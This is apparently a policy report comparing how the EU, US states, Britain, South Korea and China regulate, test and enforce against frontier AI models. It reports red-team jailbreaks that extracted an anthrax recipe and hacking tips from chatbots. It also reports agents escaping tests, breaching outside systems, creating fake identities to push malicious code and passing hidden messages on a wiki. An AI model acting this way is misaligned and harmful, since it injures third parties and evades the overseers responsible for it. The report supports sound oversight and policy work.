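Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it is meeting its duties under the Act, but does not add to those duties. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission will focus on whether signatories are following the Code. The Commission and the AI Board of member states have also confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

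Under Article 53, regulators presume that a provider complies with the law only if it follows a harmonised European standard, a formal technical standard that would replace the Code for this purpose once published. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing the Code when it calls it a "presumption of conformity". Samwald and colleagues also note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could follow it and still lose a case, although the Commission would presumably need a strong reason to bring one.

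A company that does not sign the Code has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It must report its measures and explain how they meet each duty. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's, so in practice the Code is a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials know less about its methods.

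A provider can choose which chapters to sign and can withdraw at any time. xAI signed only the safety chapter. For the first year, until its enforcement powers began, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires the imagined company to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. When it releases the model, the company must also publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A frontier developer below the law's revenue threshold has to publish only the basic facts.

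Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from its published documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

California requires a company's framework to explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must not deploy it. The company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, writing that safety will depend partly on developers "taking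 due care".

New York's RAISE Act copies most of these duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes slightly further by requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects. The company must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the new supervisory office's costs. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but a company can register by supplying information and paying, without having to prove that its model is safe.

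The new office can make rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements, so developers' duties in New York may grow without another vote in the legislature. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states therefore largely let companies decide how much outsiders will check.

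### South Korea

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act contains the safety duties for high-performance AI, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that an operator may have to adopt a risk management plan and user protection measures that cover the system's whole life cycle. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice under the act that would require developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents and submit the results.

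These steps resemble the EU's sequence more than California's publication rules. South Korea's science minister can inspect a company and order it to correct or suspend its conduct, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, so the government does not have to accept the company's own view of whether it has done enough.

South Korea's legal safety duties for frontier AI began more than five months after the EU's and three weeks after California's. Officials regarded them as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), and South Korea may have been the first single country to adopt such duties.

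### Following a policy and meeting a standard

The laws combine two kinds of duty. One is to have a safety policy and follow it, which an authority can enforce by checking whether the company did what it promised. The other is to manage risk well enough to meet a legal standard, even if the company's own policy requires less.

| Jurisdiction | Safety policy | Standard beyond the policy |
|---|---|---|
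| European Union | Signatories of the Code must adopt and follow one | Must assess and mitigate systemic risks and keep the model adequately secure |
| California | Large developers must publish and follow one | No required level of safety |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish and follow one | No required level of safety |
| South Korea | May have to adopt a risk management plan | Must take safety measures across the life cycle |
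| United Kingdom | Some companies have promised to publish and follow one | None in law |

The EU and South Korean standards mostly concern how a company manages risk, and neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. But the EU's duty to mitigate risk requires more than following a policy, because the Commission can argue that a company's safeguards are inadequate even if the company did everything its framework promised.

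### Britain's voluntary commitments

British law imposes none of these duties on frontier developers. The government has relied on commitments companies made at international summits. Before the Bletchley Park summit, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and at the summit several companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models.

The promises became more specific at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That last promise is stronger than anything in California's law, although no British authority can enforce it.

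Companies seem to have done better at keeping their promise to publish frameworks than at defining intolerable risk, as they also promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with capability thresholds. But in July 2025 CSET wrote that recent assessments of frontier companies had found acceptable levels of risk "almost universally undefined". It also cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

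Later that year, California's legislature similarly found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word in 2026. These findings suggest that voluntary publication alone produced uneven results, though they concern frontier developers in general, not only those that signed in Seoul, and some companies may have improved since.

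The AI Act still binds British developers that offer models in the EU. The European Commission lists Google, which owns the London-based Google DeepMind, as a signatory of the full Code.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Developers set most of their own risk thresholds under the EU's Code, the two American state laws and the Seoul commitments. CSET warned that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution when companies have so much discretion.

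Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each able to solve hacking challenges that take an expert 20 hours. One company set its threshold for stronger safeguards at eight hours and the other at 40. The first must add the safeguards before release, while the second can release its model without them. Both would be following their frameworks, although the danger to the public is the same.

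A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies can also discourage them from setting ambitious ones. A company with an eight-hour threshold has more chances to break its promise than one with a 40-hour threshold, so its lawyers may advise a higher number or vaguer wording.

The main argument for letting companies choose is that the science changes too quickly for fixed rules. A legislature that wrote a particular hacking test into law might find within a year that every new model could pass it, or that developers had trained their models on the answers. The European Commission expects even the Code to need periodic updates, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years. The Code partly avoids the problem by requiring "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond current best practice, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without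 an amendment.

CSET also defends the Code on the grounds that companies must define their thresholds in advance, so they cannot simply adjust them when a profitable model fails a test. This helps, but a signatory can still update its framework. The Code requires it to record what it changed and why, and to show the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. California gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. These rules make it harder to weaken a threshold quietly, but they don't prohibit companies from weakening one.

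Rapid change is a convincing reason not to fix test methods in law, but a weaker reason not to fix the acceptable level of risk. A better hacking test does not help a government decide how large a chance of catastrophe its citizens should accept. SB 53 already defines catastrophic harm by fixed thresholds for casualties and dollar damage, without prescribing a test. A legislature could also set a maximum probability for such harm and let companies choose how to estimate it.

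Such a limit would be hard to enforce today. If a company can describe a risk only as "moderate", a regulator cannot tell whether it is above or below one in 10,000. Until the estimates improve, a more practical safeguard is an authority with the expertise and power to reject a company's threshold. The AI Office can demand a company's reasoning for a threshold and challenge the threshold under the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks. California's Attorney General can act when a company breaks its framework, but a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it appears to comply with SB 53.

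## How governments get to test the models

In the United Kingdom and the United States, government bodies normally test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, but it will probably have to wait until the model is on the market. China requires a security assessment before a company opens a chatbot to the public, though most of the tests concern the content of the chatbot's answers.

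| | United Kingdom | United States (federal) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | AISI | NSA and other agencies; CAISI | European Commission, through the AI Office | Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices |
| Legal basis | None; agreements with developers | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary; CAISI's agreements | Article 92 of the AI Act; Regulation 2026/1755 | Article 17 of the Interim Measures |
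| Access | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards | Anything from ordinary use to source code and weights | The finished service and the company's own assessment |
| Who learns the result | The developer, British security agencies and, in part, the public | The government and, "as appropriate", the developer | The Commission; no duty to publish | The regulator and the company; the public sees a list of filed services |
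| Can it stop a release? | No | Not under the order, but export controls have taken models offline | Yes, by an urgent interim measure | Yes, for public services |

### The United Kingdom

Developers decide whether AISI sees a model, how early and in what form. Narayan, the British AI minister, called the institute's early access "really, really unique" in August 2026 and said that only the United States also had it, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

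The institute's staff of about 100 come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its government funding is £360 million, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, gives a grant of £240 million in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £360 million and £240 million figures may cover different periods.

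Much of AISI's work is trying to make models do what their developers trained them to refuse. In one session in the spring of 2026, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on models, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Indian Express reported that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. AISI gives its results to the developers so that they can fix the gaps. These tests measure the strength of a model's safeguards, but they do not by themselves show that the anthrax recipe would work or that a novice could follow it.

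The institute's cyber tests measure a dangerous ability more directly. In a "cyber range", a model attacks a simulated computer network and must complete a long chain of steps to succeed. In April 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and estimated that the same attack would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

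A month later AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two ranges (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The model solved one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the exact rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

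AISI also estimated that models' performance on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. The faster rate amounts to an almost sixfold improvement in a year, rather than nearly threefold. AISI was unsure whether this pace would last. To make the models comparable, it limited each task to 2.5 million tokens. In other experiments it allowed up to 100 million and found that recent models benefited most from a larger allowance. The published scores therefore probably understate what an attacker with enough time and money could achieve.

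Testing at this depth carries its own risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team saw data leaving a testing system through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In ten of them, a model had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried unsuccessfully to press a volunteer on the software site GitHub into approving malicious code. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol involved real external accounts and services and were unnecessary for the task, according to a congressman's letter to OpenAI published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

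AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. It acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators have good reason to remove filters, which can hide what a model can do. But a government body that removes them needs containment at least as good as the developer's, whether it gets the model by agreement or by law.

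AISI publishes part of its work and shares findings with Britain's national security agencies. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. The results gave outsiders an independent check on Anthropic's description of a model they could not use. If a developer rejected AISI's findings, though, the institute could only try to persuade the company or warn ministers and the public.

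### The United States

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models to review, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model next.

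The White House order provides for up to 30 days of government access immediately before a model's release to partners, so officials could have the model well before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be within its terms. The full 30 days contain about 21 working days, roughly the time that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for testing most risks.

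The White House arranged to discuss the finished framework with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document, and that people familiar with the plans had told Politico it would cover only the most advanced models from American developers. If so, the framework would not cover a Chinese open-weight model with the same hacking capabilities, even though Americans could download it.

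CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through the process because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it, calling the process "productive".

The columnist in Semafor defended the secrecy. In his view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to classify the test questions and some of the results, but not the procedure. Officials could publish the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the consequences of a bad result without helping hackers.

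CAISI tests models under its separate agreements with five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By May 2026 it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. On paper, CAISI's access is similar to AISI's, and its agreements cover national security risks in general, while the order focuses on hacking.

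CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

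Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Since the centre no longer publishes its findings, outsiders would have little chance of noticing political interference.

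The order is voluntary, but the government has used other means to halt access to models. Five U.S. senators described one case in a letter of 3 August 2026. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

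The department used export controls, a power that predates the order. The order rules out mandatory licensing but leaves intact the powers agencies already have under other laws. In a similar case that month, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still called Altman to warn him against a public release without government approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware.

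The senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns. They objected to its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and asked for a public framework written into law, with a way for companies to present evidence and appeal. Currently, a developer can legally decline a test but cannot know whether officials will then use a different law to stop its model.

### The European Union

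Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's consent in two situations, after consulting the board of member states. The office can check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the documents and answers it has already obtained are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. Before requesting access, the office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

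The Act itself mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is more specific. The Commission can ask for:

- access through APIs
- internal access
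- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model

The list is not exhaustive, and access can extend to everything the provider's employees have. Each kind of access allows different tests. An evaluator with API access can ask the model questions as a customer would. An evaluator with the weights can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or study its internal workings for signs that it behaves differently under test. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help officials check whether the weights are secure against theft.

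The regulation also deals with ways a company could comply in name only. The Commission sets a deadline and can specify the speed and capacity its tests need, since a slow connection could make a large evaluation impossible. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the work. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of officials' use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise a company could read the test questions and train its next model on them. But developers also use logs to detect intruders, so switching them off makes the Commission's own security more important.

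According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect on 2 August. The Office can also appoint outside experts, either from its scientific panel or through an open call. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, the Commission might struggle to find enough qualified people, because many specialist evaluators work for the companies whose models they test.

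As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not used its power to demand access to a model by early December 2026. It had taken an earlier step in August by making formal requests for information. By law, it can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that the information from such requests is insufficient.

The main limit on the EU's power is that the Commission would have difficulty demanding a model before a company puts it on the market, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. AISI often sees models before that point. The Commission can still order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and it can act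 before it opens the proceedings that lead to a fine. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings, so European citizens may learn less from its compulsory evaluations than from AISI's voluntary ones.

### China

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots for the general public, and companies must complete both steps before launch.

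The company carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside firm. The method comes from a technical document that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024, and from the national standard that succeeded it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, including content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 and must find at least 90% acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

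The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can try the service for itself before the national regulator decides. The regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process, but not their scores. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, far more than any Western testing body has examined. Officials can also demand explanations of a service's training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

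China therefore has the strongest routine control over public launches, but its tests are a poor guide to frontier risks. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help to make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the tests for the 31 listed risks do not specifically cover any of those abilities. A pass mark of 90% may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too low for instructions on spreading a pathogen. A model that a company uses only internally needs no assessment.

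### The dispute over British access in 2026

AISI's agreements did not guarantee it access to new models before release. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for a limited group of approved organisations without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had been left out of the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies.

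The institute still had access to some models, and around the same time it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, cited this test but acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He explained that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* later reported.

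On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

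The official's description does not necessarily conflict with AISI's test of Astra, since OpenAI had also submitted that model for US review. It is less clear why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the White House's request. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report. That suggests Washington had some say in the decision, which Anthropic did not explain publicly.

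It is also uncertain how much testing AISI missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September. Those models were already on sale when the request became public, so AISI could have used the ordinary versions like any other customer. But it could not have removed the safeguards without the companies' help, and it was too late to find flaws before release.

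The Trump administration then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that Britain had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers to keep its access, and that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also reported that AISI again had access to major American models before their release. It is not publicly known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

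### What a legal right would have changed

AISI needed the goodwill of both the US government and the developers. The White House's request had no more legal force than AISI's requests, but the developers had stronger reasons to respect it. Politico described them as having to choose between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had also seen in June that the Commerce Department could make it take two models offline within hours, and AISI had no comparable power.

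A British statute would probably not have given the government access to Mythos 5.1. Laws of this kind usually apply when a company offers a model in the country, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. The EU would have faced the same obstacle under Article 92. Parliament could pass a broader law requiring access to any model that could affect Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that kept the model in the United States.

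For models on general sale, such as Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, a duty to allow testing before a British launch could have made a difference. The companies could have told the White House that British law required the testing. The administration would then have had to accept it or turn its own request into a binding order, for instance through export controls. Under such an order, a company could have obeyed both governments only by delaying its British launch until the Americans had finished. AISI would still have seen the model before the British public did.

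British ministers have not chosen that course. Narayan said in August that he would consider a law to force testing before deployment if necessary. After his October speech, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In November the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The regulator it proposed could also require independent checks of developers' safety claims and pause high-risk training.

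Legal powers to test models are of little use without people who can exercise them, and the EU has not yet shown that it can. The Commission has extensive powers but is not known to have carried out a compulsory test of any model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release without any legal power to do so. Developers have a reason to cooperate with AISI because its experts help them find flaws. In September this incentive remained, but for a few weeks pressure from Washington was stronger.

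The White House had asked for American agencies to test first, not for AISI to be excluded permanently. An agreement between the two governments that set the order of testing and limited how long the first tester could take would have addressed that request more directly than a British statute. The agreement would still have needed the developers' consent, unless Britain also made testing a condition of launch.

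## How incidents are reported, investigated and punished

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. California's reporting duty covers fewer incidents, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's similar rules start on 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom has no reporting duty for developers. The first serious test of these rules came in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems.

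### What developers have to report

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Injury or death after a theft of weights or a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Much the same as California |
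| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no number of days. The Code of Practice does, and its deadlines run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

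- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Companies must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. After the first report, the company must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

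California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

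California requires developers to report an incident only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. It encourages them to report incidents with smaller models. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the law would not require the company to report even a fatal incident with one of them.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The shorter deadline gives officials earlier warning, but the first report will often be incomplete. California's Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and must publish a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027.

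No British law requires a frontier developer to tell the government when it loses control of a model, though such a duty has been proposed. In both Britain and the EU, data protection and cybersecurity laws can still require an organisation to report a breach of its own systems. Those reports may show that a break-in happened but not why a model attempted it.

### The agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. More cases came out over the following months, including an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government health portal. Google reported a similar breach of three companies by a Gemini model on 18 September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

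OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face resembles the cyberattacks in the Code's five-day category. Another OpenAI case is harder to classify. For two months in the spring, the company's agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki, writing about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so The Next Web found no obvious deadline for reporting the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways it did not intend.

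OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish a framework (Euronews, 2026). It had a point, because rules that define incidents by harm leave out near misses, the events regulators would most like to study to prevent something worse. Aviation authorities collect near-miss reports for this reason. But a duty to report every unintended action by a model would give officials too many trivial cases to review, so a workable rule would need a threshold, such as any unauthorised action on a system outside the company.

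The American state laws would have required even less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The laws' wording mostly supports him. None of the known breaches killed or injured anyone, and New York's act was not yet in force. California's deception category might cover an agent that hid its actions from its developer, but only if the episode also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

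### What each government learned and could do

The European Commission heard about the July cases before the public did. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand further information and to fine the companies for withholding it.

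The Commission knew less about earlier cases. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the AI Act required. OpenAI did file one about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

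Outside researchers revealed the wiki episode. A duty to report works only if the company notices the incident and recognises that it is reportable. Governments therefore need other sources of information, such as victims, independent researchers and employees.

Australia learned much later than Brussels. Its Medicare data portal was breached in June, but the government heard only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". EU law would not have helped Australia directly, because the AI Act requires a developer to inform European authorities, not the government of the country where the damage happened.

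No US federal law required OpenAI to disclose the breaches. After the Hugging Face case, members of both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). This power would be useful in an emergency that officials already knew about, but it would have done little about the wiki or the Medicare portal unless someone had told the government in time.

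Britain knew first-hand of some similar behaviour because models had attacked outside targets during AISI's own tests. AISI could study those cases and warn the developers, but its agreements did not guarantee that the companies would report their own cases to it. AISI had no power to demand the companies' records or punish them.

### How the EU can escalate a case

The AI Office normally begins with informal technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says these are its first choice and that it may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient.

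The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company must supply and set a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, since the AI Office cannot judge a company's compliance without reliable facts about its models.

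The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In some other parts of the AI Act, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for answering with false information. For providers of general-purpose models, however, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

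If a provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then use Article 93 to require the provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also order measures to reduce that risk. The provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

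The most drastic measure is to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do this fairly easily by blocking European customers. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve much less, because the developer cannot delete copies already downloaded. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also claim to have shut down one model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators could demand specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

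The Commission can impose a fine after any of these stages. It can fine a company for lying in reply to a request without first evaluating the model, or for poor risk management without first restricting the model's sale.

### How the Commission imposes a fine

The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes it as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

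The Commission can gather information, evaluate models and order corrective measures before it opens proceedings. After opening them, it sends the company its preliminary findings if it thinks the company has broken the law. The Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days for the company to reply in writing and submit evidence, and it can ignore a late reply.

Once it has the preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the evidence. It receives the documents the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full, unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the company. They cannot be company employees, and they must inform the Commission if they go to work for the company within three years of the investigation's end. These precautions matter in AI cases because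 a file might contain a competitor's training methods or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

The Commission can close the case without a fine and reopen it later for reasons such as misleading evidence, a broken commitment or a significant change in the model's systemic risks. If it fines the company, the company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

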